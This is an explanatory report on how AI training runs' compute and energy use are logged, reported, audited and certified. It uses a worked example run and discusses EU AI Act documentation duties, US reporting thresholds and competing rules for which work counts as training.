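# Logging and certifying AI training runs so that their computing power and energy use can be audited

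## What training logs and certificates are, and what an audit of them is for

A training log is a dated record of the hardware that a developer used to train an AI model. It lists the type and number of chips, how long they ran, how heavily they were used and, if anyone metered it, how much electricity they drew. A certificate is a statement by an independent body that a figure, a product or a management process meets a named standard. Companies have reason to keep training logs because computing time is expensive. Governments and researchers want to see them because the amount of computation used to train a model is a rough guide to what the model can do, and a somewhat better guide to how much electricity the training took.

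### Training runs and accelerator-hours

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model a batch of data, measures how far the model's predictions are from the data, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats this with the next batch. A training run is this whole process for one model, and for a large model it uses thousands of chips for weeks or months.

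Training runs come in stages, and it is not always obvious where a run begins. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model that a group of Swiss research institutions built in two sizes. They started from the finished Apertus 1.0, which had been trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and continued its general training, or pretraining, on roughly 2 trillion more for the larger model. The next stages were, in order, training on example answers, reinforcement learning (in which a program rewards answers that it can check), and training on pairs of better and worse answers. A log that started with version 1.5 would miss most of the computation that went into the larger model.

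Training consists almost entirely of multiplying large tables of numbers, and developers do it on accelerators, which are chips built for that arithmetic. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), so many papers use "GPU-hour" where this report uses "accelerator-hour". A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one basic arithmetic step. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) follows the usual convention of using FLOP for the amount of calculation in a run and FLOPS, with an S, for the speed of the hardware. Because the S is easy to miss, this report gives speeds in "FLOP per second".

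Developers usually calculate the number of operations after a training run, but their systems routinely record time. An accelerator-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour, so eight accelerators running for three hours use 24 accelerator-hours. Cloud companies bill for accelerators by the hour. On a shared cluster, a program called a scheduler assigns accelerators to jobs and records how many each job received and when it started and stopped. The data needed for a training log therefore exists before any regulator asks for it, and when a developer rents its accelerators, the cloud company also has a copy.

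Two small research projects show how the bookkeeping works. *Permute-then-Adapt* (2026) multiplies the number of GPUs by the elapsed time in allocation records, which gives 43.97 GPU-hours for 30 jobs. That includes setting up and saving each job but not waiting in the queue. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026) takes its totals from completed reservations and checks them against the number of GPUs times the length of the lease. Three GPUs leased for 1.484 hours, for instance, come to 4.452 GPU-hours. An earlier tally for one of its experiments came to only 10,178 GPU-seconds because it was made before the last reservation. Adding that reservation raised the total by about 60%, to 16,234. Anyone with the list of reservations can retrace this correction, which is much of what an auditor would want to do.

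An accelerator-hour measures how long a chip is occupied, which includes time spent waiting for data or for a failed neighbour to restart. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026) therefore reports about 10,347 GPU-hours as a record of hardware used, and separately estimates the number of operations to compare models. Allocated hours, during which the scheduler reserved a chip for the run, can exceed active hours, during which the chip was computing. Even an active chip runs well below its theoretical peak speed, and the share of that peak that a run achieves is called its utilisation.

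*Apertus* (2025) puts the main run of the larger Apertus model at around 6 million GPU-hours, 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The GPU-hours are an underestimate because they omit failures, downtime and the loading of the model. The electricity figure is based on an assumed 560 watts per chip over 90 days on 4,096 chips, which comes to about 8.8 million GPU-hours. Each figure is valid on its own terms, but dividing the electricity by the reported GPU-hours would give a power draw per chip that nobody assumed or measured.

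From here on, we use an invented training run as the worked example. Its developer reserves 10,000 accelerators, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, for 60 days, which makes 14.4 million allocated accelerator-hours. The chips are active for 90% of that time, or 12.96 million accelerator-hours, at 40% utilisation. The allocation is about five times the 2.788 million hours that DeepSeek reported for training its V3 model, a figure *Position* (2026) uses in its own worked example.

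### Log, report, audit, certificate

Having one of these four does not mean having the others, though people often speak as if it did. In the example run, the log is the file of dated entries, each recording a block of chips, the job it ran, the start and stop times, and the measured power. The log may have millions of lines and normally stays inside the company.

A report is a figure taken from the log and given to someone else, such as "14.4 million accelerator-hours". The figure depends on the developer's choices. The developer could have reported 12.96 million just as truthfully, and could have included or left out a week of tests before the run. Readers cannot tell which choices the developer made unless the report states them.

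In an audit, someone independent of the developer checks the evidence behind the reported figure. An auditor might compare a sample of entries with cloud invoices, recalculate the total, ask why a block of chips is missing from the file for nine days, and then state how confident they are in the result. Auditors call that statement assurance, which can be "limited" or, at a higher level of confidence, "reasonable".

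A certificate also ties the finding to a published standard. Its scope matters because a body might certify that the developer's record-keeping process meets a standard without having checked the 14.4 million figure.

Current practice mostly relies on developers' reports without verifying them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the rules of three jurisdictions that attach duties to large amounts of training computation, and finds that all three rely on figures the developers supply. None has an independent technical means of confirming that a figure is accurate or that a developer disclosed every relevant run. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the verification of computing workloads as an unsolved problem.

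Certification has been even more limited. A guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, *Will businesses or laws and regulations ever prioritise environmental sustainability*, written in or after 2023, found no institution or process through which a company could certify an AI model's sustainability, and suggested copying LEED, the rating scheme for green buildings. Newer standards have not entirely filled this gap. ETSI's *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026), from the European telecommunications standards body, require an assessment to include a statement of full or partial compliance. The statement is part of the assessor's own report, so by itself it is only the assessor's declaration.

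### Three uses for an auditable log

Regulators would use a log to find out whether the total number of operations used to train a model exceeds a legal threshold (10^25 FLOP in the EU AI Act). Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, explain why the threshold is set in operations. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, outsiders can check hardware use without seeing the model's design, and the number tracks spending, which keeps small developers out of scope. They want companies to report the duration of training, the number and type of accelerators, the expected utilisation and the basic architecture, so that an official can redo the estimate. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that developers could disclose the expected dates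 and computation in advance, publicly or to trusted partners. An auditor could then compare this forecast with the finished log.

For this purpose, what a log covers often matters more than how precise it is. If the recorded total is three times the threshold, it can be off by a factor of two and the model will still be over the threshold. Leaving out a stage of training is more serious. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90–99% of training computation when legislators drafted the EU AI Act. Developers have since come to rely on methods that regulatory counts often miss, such as generating artificial training data or training one model on another's outputs, so even an accurate log could lead the regulator to the wrong conclusion if it covers only pretraining.

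Energy and emissions accounting uses the training log to establish how much electricity the hardware used, where, and what share of a building's consumption belongs to the run. Accelerator-hours help a great deal when nobody has published meter readings. *Made in Hungary* (2026) estimates the carbon footprint of several Hungarian language models from their published hardware and accelerator-hours. For RACKA, it estimates 1,244.6 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, about 3.5% below the 1,290 its developers had reported. The agreement shows that both calculations used similar assumptions, which is useful but weaker evidence than a meter reading. The publication for another model, CHATPULI, gives no training time, so an estimate for it cannot start from reported hours.

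The second situation is more common. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) could take GPU-hours directly for only 131 (15%) of the notable models in Epoch AI's database, and could estimate them for another 103. In a smaller check, *Position* looked at ten releases on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Four releases, all base models, disclosed GPU-hours, and one disclosed energy. None of the five models adapted from those four disclosed GPU-hours.

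The last use of an audit is to check compliance with a promise or treaty that limits training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or for ways of verifying them. Four specify limits, with ceilings on a single run ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The strictest would also require licensing or monitoring starting at 10^22 FLOP and at clusters equivalent to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The United Nations science brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists computing power among the most promising things to verify, since even developers struggle to verify many properties of the models themselves.

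An inspector under such a treaty has to check that the log is complete and its entries are accurate. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an obvious way to cheat, in which a developer with its own data centre states that 80% of its chips are serving users and 20% are training, when all of them are working on one large run. The developer could also present the parts of one run as several unrelated smaller ones. In either case, the log could record the accelerator-hours correctly and misstate only what they were used for. Readings from the chips are not conclusive either. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a proposal for a shared public archive of such readings, points out that accelerators already report their power draw, clock speed and temperature, but through software that the operator controls and could tamper with.

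These uses can require different accounting even for ordinary events. Suppose the developer of the example run had first spent ten days on an attempt using the same chips, then discarded the result, adding 2.4 million accelerator-hours. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, an industry body's publication, would exclude discarded versions from training compute because nothing from them ends up in the final model. An energy account should include those hours because the electricity was still used, though the Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (2026) acknowledges that the impact of failed runs is hard to attribute to any one system. A treaty inspector would have the most interest in those hours, because the developer may still have the discarded model on a disk. It is sensible to log everything and make any exclusions in the report, where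 an auditor can see them.

### The missing accounting standard

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that many large companies already log computing use by project, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft give cloud customers tools to do the same. But it found that no generally accepted standard for compute accounting existed, and that methods sometimes differed between divisions of a single company. CSET contrasted this with financial accounting, where companies follow shared rules such as the Generally Accepted Accounting Principles. Those rules let an investor compare two firms and an auditor know what a correct entry looks like.

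This still largely holds for counting operations. Regulators can issue guidance for their own laws, but Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no standard method for measuring training compute across different kinds of model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) identified only one earlier set of openly available guidelines, from the Frontier Model Forum, and the two conflict. *Practical Principles* would count all of a project's computation except work done solely to reduce risks to society and the computation behind pre-existing open resources, and it would require an itemised account. The Forum's rules exclude discarded branches. The two totals would differ by about a sixth on the example run with its abandoned first attempt.

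Environmental accounting has moved further. ETSI and the International Telecommunication Union jointly developed their 2026 guidelines, which have equivalent technical content. Under these guidelines, assessors should use measured kilowatt-hours where available, must report training separately, and may divide the footprint of a shared data centre by energy or by time. The option to divide by time gives accelerator-hours a formal role. The G7 French Presidency's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (2026) lists 13 standards, methods and tools, some for training and some only for the use of finished models. Only P7100, a project of the engineers' association IEEE, has counts of operations among its listed indicators. It also aims to separate AI computing from other work in a data centre. IEEE approved the project in June 2024, and its page for the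 working group lists no finished standard.

Developers still choose their own rules for counting computing time. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports roughly 53,000 GPU-hours for a model aimed at Indian languages, excluding tests, retries and discarded runs. For one stage, which taught the model to handle long documents, it counts allocated cluster time, including start-up and recovery. *Apertus* excludes downtime, and *Permute-then-Adapt* includes set-up but not queueing. All three state their rules, so an auditor could check each total against them, but the totals are not comparable with one another.

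## What the law already makes developers record

Developers have no common accounting standard, but since 2 August 2025 the EU AI Act has required companies that release general-purpose AI models to document the computation and energy used in training. American lawmakers have instead mostly used training computation to decide which companies a law covers.

### The AI Act's duties

Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively,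 but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Annex XI of the Act requires a provider's technical documentation to include the computational resources used for training (for instance the number of operations), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A provider that does not know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computational resources, so an error in the computing record can carry over into the energy figure. The annex requires only totals, not the dated entries, job records or meter readings behind them.

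Providers of the largest models must first notify the Commission. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have "systemic risk", meaning the large-scale harm that the most advanced models could do, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Article 52 sets a deadline of two weeks from when the model meets this threshold or the provider learns that it will. Because companies reserve their chips well in advance, they are expected under the guidelines to estimate the total before the main pretraining run begins.

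In the example run, multiplying the active time by the peak speed and the utilisation gives about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The run would pass the threshold after about 32 days, but the two weeks for notification would start earlier, when the developer could tell from its own plan that this would happen. In the notification, the developer must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the calculation, including any approximations. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model anyway and may fine the provider.

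The guidelines come closest to requiring logs where they advise providers whose estimate falls below the threshold to closely monitor their actual and expected computing use during training and for the rest of the model's life. A developer planning a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP could hardly do that without a running tally, but the advice doesn't specify a format for the tally or how long to keep it.

Article 53 requires providers to draw up the Annex XI documentation, keep it current and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, open-source models are exempt if their developers make no money from them, license them freely and publish the parameters and architecture, and if the models are not classed as posing systemic risk. The larger Apertus model is below the systemic-risk threshold. If it also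 meets the other conditions, its developers did not have to prepare the figures they have published, even for the authorities.

Companies that adapt someone else's model also have a wide exemption. They become providers only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and even then they must document only their own changes. For a model from the example run, a third is 4.8 million allocated accelerator-hours at the same efficiency. Another company could therefore train the model for a further 4 million accelerator-hours without having to document it. If the original developer did the same work, it would count under the guidelines as part of the same model's lifecycle, and the developer would have to update its documentation.

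Article 53(5) of the Act also lets the Commission make these figures comparable by adopting a delegated act, a piece of secondary legislation, that sets how providers measure and calculate computation and energy. The Commission has not used this power. Its guidelines suggest formulas for computation, with a 30% margin of error, but each provider still chooses its own method for energy.

### The Model Documentation Form, filled in for the example run

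Most large developers meet the documentation duty through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025. Signatories can leave the code at any time and demonstrate compliance in some other way (Ebert, Gamazaychikov et al., 2026, *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation*). The code's transparency chapter includes a *Model Documentation Form*, which turns the short list in Annex XI into specific boxes. Much of the form covers matters other than training resources, such as the model's licence, intended uses and training data. For the example run, the developer would complete the boxes on training resources as follows.

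| Field | Entry for the AI Office | Entry for national authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Training time in wall-clock days | 6 × 10^1 days (at least one significant figure) | 1–3 months |
| Training time in hardware days | 6 × 10^5 days, with the chip named (at least one significant figure) | None |
| Computation | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP (at least two significant figures) | 10^25 FLOP |
| Energy | Megawatt-hours (at least two significant figures), or "N/A" | The same |
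| Method for each total | A written description | The same |

Wall-clock days are the days between the start and end of the period. A hardware day is one chip for one day, so 14.4 million accelerator-hours divided by 24 gives 600,000 hardware days. A developer that used two types of chip would give a separate figure for each.

The provider has to describe the period it measured, but the form does not define whether a hardware day means allocated or active time. The example run took 540,000 hardware days of active time, which rounds to 5 × 10^5. If the developer counted allocated time and included the ten-day attempt it abandoned, the total would be 700,000, or 7 × 10^5. Both entries are truthful, but the second is 40% higher. An official comparing two developers would learn more from the description of the period than from the number.

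Rounding to one significant figure, the minimum the form requires, adds further uncertainty that depends on the first digit. An entry of 6 × 10^5 could stand for anything from 550,000 to just under 650,000 hardware days, or about 8% either way. An entry of 1 × 10^5 could stand for anything from 95,000 to just under 150,000. A developer that used 149,000 hardware days could therefore make the same entry as one that used 100,000, a difference of nearly 1.2 million accelerator-hours. The true figure can exceed the entry by almost 50% when the first digit is 1, about 25% when it is 2 and about 6% when it is 9.

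The minimum precision for computation is stricter, at two significant figures. Rounding can then change the total by at most 5%, and by less than 3% for the example run's 1.9 × 10^25. This precision can mislead a reader, because the developer may have estimated the utilisation, and an error in that estimate would make the total wrong by the same percentage.

Even with this rounding, the AI Office could check the reported figures against one another. Running 600,000 hardware days at the peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second would produce about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The reported 1.9 × 10^25 is 37% of that, or between 33% and 41% allowing for rounding, which is believable for a large run. A result of 80% would suggest a mistake. The provider also reports the number of parameters and the amount of training data to two significant figures, so officials can use these to estimate the number of operations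 separately. But if a developer left a whole stage of training out of both the hours and the operations, the ratio between them could still look normal.

The energy box is the least demanding. A provider may enter "N/A" if it cannot make an estimate because a cloud company or chip supplier has withheld critical information, but it should state what kind of information is missing. The form does not list what counts as critical. If the developer of the example run had rented its accelerators, it would know the chip model and the hours from its invoices and could multiply the hours by the chip's rated power, so an "N/A" from that developer would deserve a follow-up question. The box also leaves open whether to include cooling and other building overheads, so two providers could report on different bases, each explaining its choice in the recommended 100 words.

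A provider keeps the completed form and sends the AI Office and national authorities their versions only if the AI Office requests them. Each request must state a legal basis and a purpose, and cover only what is strictly necessary. Companies that build products on the model receive some of the form's entries without asking, but not those on training time, computation or energy. Ebert and colleagues object that confidentiality rules leave researchers, campaigners and the public without any of this information.

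The form is also tied to a model on the market, but much of a company's computing never leads to one. Ebert and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 5.7% of OpenAI's compute budget in 2024, while research and development took 64.5%. A developer could therefore document every released model perfectly without reporting most of its accelerator-hours to the authorities.

### Enforcement since August 2026

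For the first year, the Commission had no power to punish a provider for poor documentation. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information and documents, obtain access to models, and order a provider to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

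The Office intends to use these powers sparingly. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as the Office's first choice, with formal powers in reserve. The Office also has limited capacity, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It may get new evidence from a confidential channel it has opened for people who work with providers to report violations, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An engineer could use the channel to report that a developer had left a stage of training out of its documentation.

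The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after attacks involving AI, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Training compute and energy are not among the reported subjects. That is understandable after a summer of security incidents, but it means that nobody outside the Commission and the companies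 has evidence of how adequate officials find the documentation on compute and energy.

Rules for measuring energy seem a long way off. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) described an internal Commission note that the news service MLex had seen. The note listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year and energy reporting as "de-prioritised", though it was unclear whether that ruled out adoption in 2026. Even the threshold review had produced no commitment by April, when Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months.

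The legislation of July 2026 did not set methods for measuring computation or energy. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers how the Commission evaluates models and conducts proceedings that may end in a fine. The "Digital Omnibus", a set of amendments to the AI Act, mainly postponed other duties. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for AI systems in high-risk uses such as employment and policing, and August 2028 for those that serve as safety components in products. From those dates, providers of high-risk systems will also have to document training compute, but not energy.

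It is less certain whether the Commission has revised its guidelines on general-purpose models. The original text is dated 18 July 2025, but Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another. The 10^23 FLOP criterion the firm describes matches the original.

### Reporting duties in the United States

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, came closer to a reporting system for training compute than any later American measure. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The reports would cover current and planned training, the ownership and protection of the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The order initially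 set the threshold for these clusters at a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second.

A report on a cluster would have shown officials how fast its chips could work, but not how many hours any training run had used. The department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the proposal.

The example run would have fallen below both thresholds. Its computation is less than a fifth of the threshold for models, and its cluster of 10,000 accelerators is a tenth of the reportable size. At the same pace, the run would have needed about 320 days to reach 10^26 operations. A developer could therefore have to notify the European Commission within two weeks without having to report anything to the US government.

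California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, release a transparency report with each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents to the state. A company needs some count of its operations to know whether the law applies, but SB 53 does not require it to file that count or to record accelerator-hours or electricity use.

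New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to determine which developers it covers, and it requires safety policies and incident reports from them but no record of computation. Another Californian law, AB 2013, requires developers to post summaries of their training data, but Ebert and colleagues note that it leaves out compute and energy.

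### Raw logs and certificates

None of these laws requires a developer to keep or submit raw training logs, and none requires an independent body to certify the developer's computation or energy figures. Ebert and colleagues surveyed environmental rules in eleven jurisdictions and found binding energy disclosure for AI models only in the EU. Elsewhere, governments that regulate computing's electricity use mostly do so at the level of whole data centres. China sets efficiency standards for data centres but no specific transparency duties for them or for AI, and Japan requires large energy users to report. The survey covers environmental law, so it is better evidence on energy than on computation.

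The AI Act uses the words "logs" and "certificates" for high-risk systems, but with different meanings from those in this report. The logs record events while a finished system is in use. The certificates, which some high-risk systems will need, confirm that a system or its maker's quality management meets the Act's requirements. An assessor may see the figure for training compute in the technical file, but the certificate does not separately confirm that figure.

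A European developer still has a practical reason to keep its logs. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for existing documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance, which could include the records behind a reported compute total. Supplying incorrect or misleading information can itself lead to a fine. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces the time limits. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each request for documents restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years plus any time spent in court. A developer that deletes its scheduler records after a year may later have to defend a total such as 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP with little more than the paragraph it wrote about its method.

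## Deciding what goes into the log

A developer that may have to defend its compute or energy total years later needs a record that lets someone else recalculate it. Erben and colleagues want providers to report certain figures and also to keep the cluster's specifications for each phase of training and the method and assumptions behind their estimate. The specification below adds what an energy accountant or a treaty inspector would need.

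### The fields and who fills them in

Besides the scheduler's records and cloud invoices, a log can draw on telemetry, the stream of readings in which chips report their own activity and power draw. The training software records its settings and speed, and power meters measure electricity. For the example run, an entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| Run and model | Run 17 of model M | Training software |
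| Purpose | Pretraining | Project lead, by hand |
| Inputs and outputs | Dataset D4, no earlier model; saved versions 1–240 | Training software |
| Site | Data hall 2, with its address | Data-centre operator |
| Accelerators | 10,000 of one named type, peak 10^15 FLOP per second | Scheduler; maker's data sheet |
| Start and stop | 1 March 2026, 00:00, to 30 April 2026, 00:00 (UTC) | Scheduler |
| Allocated hours | 14.4 million | Scheduler; cloud invoice |
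| Active hours | 12.96 million | Chip telemetry |
| Number format | 16-bit | Training software |
| Utilisation | 40% of peak while active | Training software |
| Restarts | 288, averaging 30 minutes each | Scheduler |
| Electricity | Meter numbers, with opening and closing readings in kilowatt-hours | Power meters |
| Outcome | Model kept | Project lead, by hand |

An auditor can use the last column to judge how far to trust each row. If the developer rents its chips, the auditor can check the allocated hours against the provider's invoice. Nobody outside the company has a matching record of the purpose, and that is the field a dishonest developer would most want to change.

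The number format is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Halving the bits typically doubles a chip's peak speed, so 40% utilisation means about twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16. Erben and colleagues point out that telemetry cannot separate the utilisation of two programs that share a chip. If the programs use different formats, Erben and colleagues would assume the smaller one, which could overstate the total number of operations. A developer can avoid the problem by never sharing a chip between logged jobs.

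Developers should start a new entry whenever the number of chips, their type, the format or the purpose changes. The formula in the European Commission's guidelines works only for a period with a constant number of chips, so developers apply it to each period and add up the results. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) includes a record of this kind for a model that Thomson Reuters built from an existing open model. The record lists the number of chips, duration in seconds, peak speed and utilisation for each of seven blocks, which total 87,842 GPU-hours. Two of the blocks cover 32 chips that ran other models to score the model's answers during reinforcement learning, so readers who don't count scoring as training can subtract those 6,441 GPU-hours.

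The record's utilisation column is a weakness because Chen and colleagues took its values from the training of a smaller version of the model. One of these values, 35%, is uncertain by 16.5 percentage points either way. They disclose this, and a log should do the same by marking every value as measured or estimated.

A shared file format would let an auditor read many developers' logs with one program. BoAmps is an open format for reporting the energy use of AI tasks, and its *Reporting of the AI's energy consumption* explains how to fill it in. Reports are written in JSON, a plain-text format that programs can read easily, and have parts for the algorithm, dataset, hardware and measurement. Only a few parts are mandatory. Contributors can use a wattmeter or a software tool, but the project advises against tools that just multiply running time by a constant. It also asks contributors to measure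 the machine's electricity use for a few minutes before and after the task, so that readers can separate the task's use from what the machine was drawing anyway.

BoAmps includes a script that checks whether a file follows the format and lists any errors. It would detect a missing field but not a false number. The format is also designed for small, separate tasks, so the developer of the example run would have to decide how to divide 60 days on 10,000 chips into reports. Even so, extending BoAmps would be easier than having every developer invent a format.

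### Which work counts as training

A reported total includes only some of the jobs in the log. The table compares three sets of rules for choosing which jobs to count: the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the rules Erben and colleagues proposed to the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), and those in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier.

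| Work | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | *Practical Principles* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Count | Count | Count |
| Reinforcement learning | Count | Count | Count |
| Generating private training data | Count, with discarded samples | Leave out if reusable | Count |
| Failed experiments | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Training a model that scores answers | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
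| Training a "teacher" model | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Teaching a model to refuse criminal requests | Count | Count | Leave out if it adds no capability |

The Commission and its outside experts disagree most about synthetic data, which is training data generated by an AI model. Under the guidelines, a developer must count the computation used to generate any synthetic data it has not made public. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100. It can leave out the computation used to generate public synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data.

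Erben and colleagues would not count the computation used to generate synthetic data that could train another model equally well, whether or not the data is public. They compare generating it to assembling any other dataset. They add that a developer that buys such data may not know how much computation went into it, and should not end up with a lower total than one that generates its own. But they concede that a recital (an explanatory passage) of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The Commission's rule is therefore closer to the text of the law, though Erben and colleagues' rule is easier to apply.

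*It's All Training* (2026) describes a model with about 600 million parameters that the AI company PleIAs and several universities trained entirely on synthetic data. Training took 843 GPU-hours, and producing the final dataset took 6,145. Because the dataset is public, the hours spent producing it don't count toward the model's total under either rule, so the total is 843 GPU-hours.

If PleIAs had kept the data private, the total would still be 843 hours under the experts' rule, but 6,988 under the Commission's. It could also be 2,379, because the developers trained four models on the dataset and assigned a quarter of the hours spent generating it to each. The guidelines don't specify how to treat a dataset that several models share. None of these totals includes the 81,264 requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote examples for the models that generated the data. Those requests ran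 on Google's hardware, so the developers could log only the number of requests and the length of the answers.

The choice of rule can also decide whether a model passes a legal threshold. Suppose the developer of the example run had stopped after 30 days, at 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but had earlier used another 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private training data, running 5,000 of the same chips for 30 days at half the utilisation. The model would total about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP under the Commission's rule, above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but would fall below the threshold under the experts' rule. If the developer kept one generated sample in ten and counted only the computing used for those, it would report 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and wrongly conclude that the model was below the threshold.

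A developer can follow the Commission's rule only if it logs data generation as it happens, which may be months before the model is named. The sample entry therefore lists each job's input and output datasets and models, so that an auditor can trace a finished model back to the jobs that produced its data.

### Reinforcement learning, teachers and starting models

The attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning are also synthetic data, but Erben and colleagues would count them because they depend on the model's state at that moment and would be of little use for training another model. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. It needed about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and 10^11 to learn from it. A log that covered only the chips doing the learning would have missed more than 99% of this computation. Developers often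 run generation and learning on separate groups of chips, so the log needs entries for both groups.

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher". Erben and colleagues would count the computation used to generate the teacher's outputs if those outputs are detailed probabilities rather than ordinary text, but they would not count the teacher's own training. The Commission also leaves out the teacher's training, whereas *Practical Principles* would include it. If a company used the model from the example run to teach a smaller one whose own training took 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the student would be well below the EU's threshold under the Commission's rule, unless generating the teacher's outputs used a great deal of computation. Adding the 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP from the teacher's training would bring the student to about twice the threshold.

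A developer that starts from someone else's model must also decide whether to count that model's original training. Chen and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open model, and their total of 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP leaves out its original training. That is the right figure for testing whether a company has modified a model enough to become its provider. They also use it to conclude that Thomson is below 10^25 FLOP. But the Commission tells developers to include the computation behind the parameters they start from, so that comparison needs Qwen's figure as well. When a developer builds on several models, Erben and colleagues would generally count the largest total, not the sum. Under *Practical Principles*, the developer could leave Qwen out because it was free and open to everyone.

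Some developers may come to train their models continuously, so that no run has a clear start or end. Erben and colleagues suggest that these developers notify the regulator when they commit to a plan that will pass the threshold within a set period. They could also close a log entry every month and give each saved version a running total of computation that includes the previous version's. A model that starts at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and gains 2 × 10^23 a month would pass the EU's threshold in the sixth month, although each month adds only 2% of the threshold.

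### Failed runs and experiments

The Commission leaves out work that improves a model only through the lessons people learn from it, such as research into more efficient training. Erben and colleagues leave out discarded branches because, they argue, these advance the field more than any one model. Neither exclusion settles whether to count the work lost when a run crashes and restarts from its last saved version, so the log should record how much work the run repeated.

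Published figures show how much these exclusions can remove:

- In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), failed runs, pilots and calibration took about 1,000 of the original study's 48,000 GPU-hours, or 2%.
- The reported experiments in *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) took about 6,500 GPU-hours, but the whole project took about 10,000. About 35% went on pilots, infrastructure and unused runs.
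- For *It's All Training*, about 62% of the 16,044 GPU-hours on the cluster went on exploratory development.
- Scope3, a company that estimates digital emissions, puts the final training of the open model BLOOM at 24.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and its intermediate models at 35.8 tonnes.

These projects are small by commercial standards and define their categories differently, so they are weak evidence of the typical share at a large company. But they show that an auditor could not correct for missing experiments by adding a standard percentage. Scope3 therefore asks developers to disclose GPU-hours for intermediate and final models separately.

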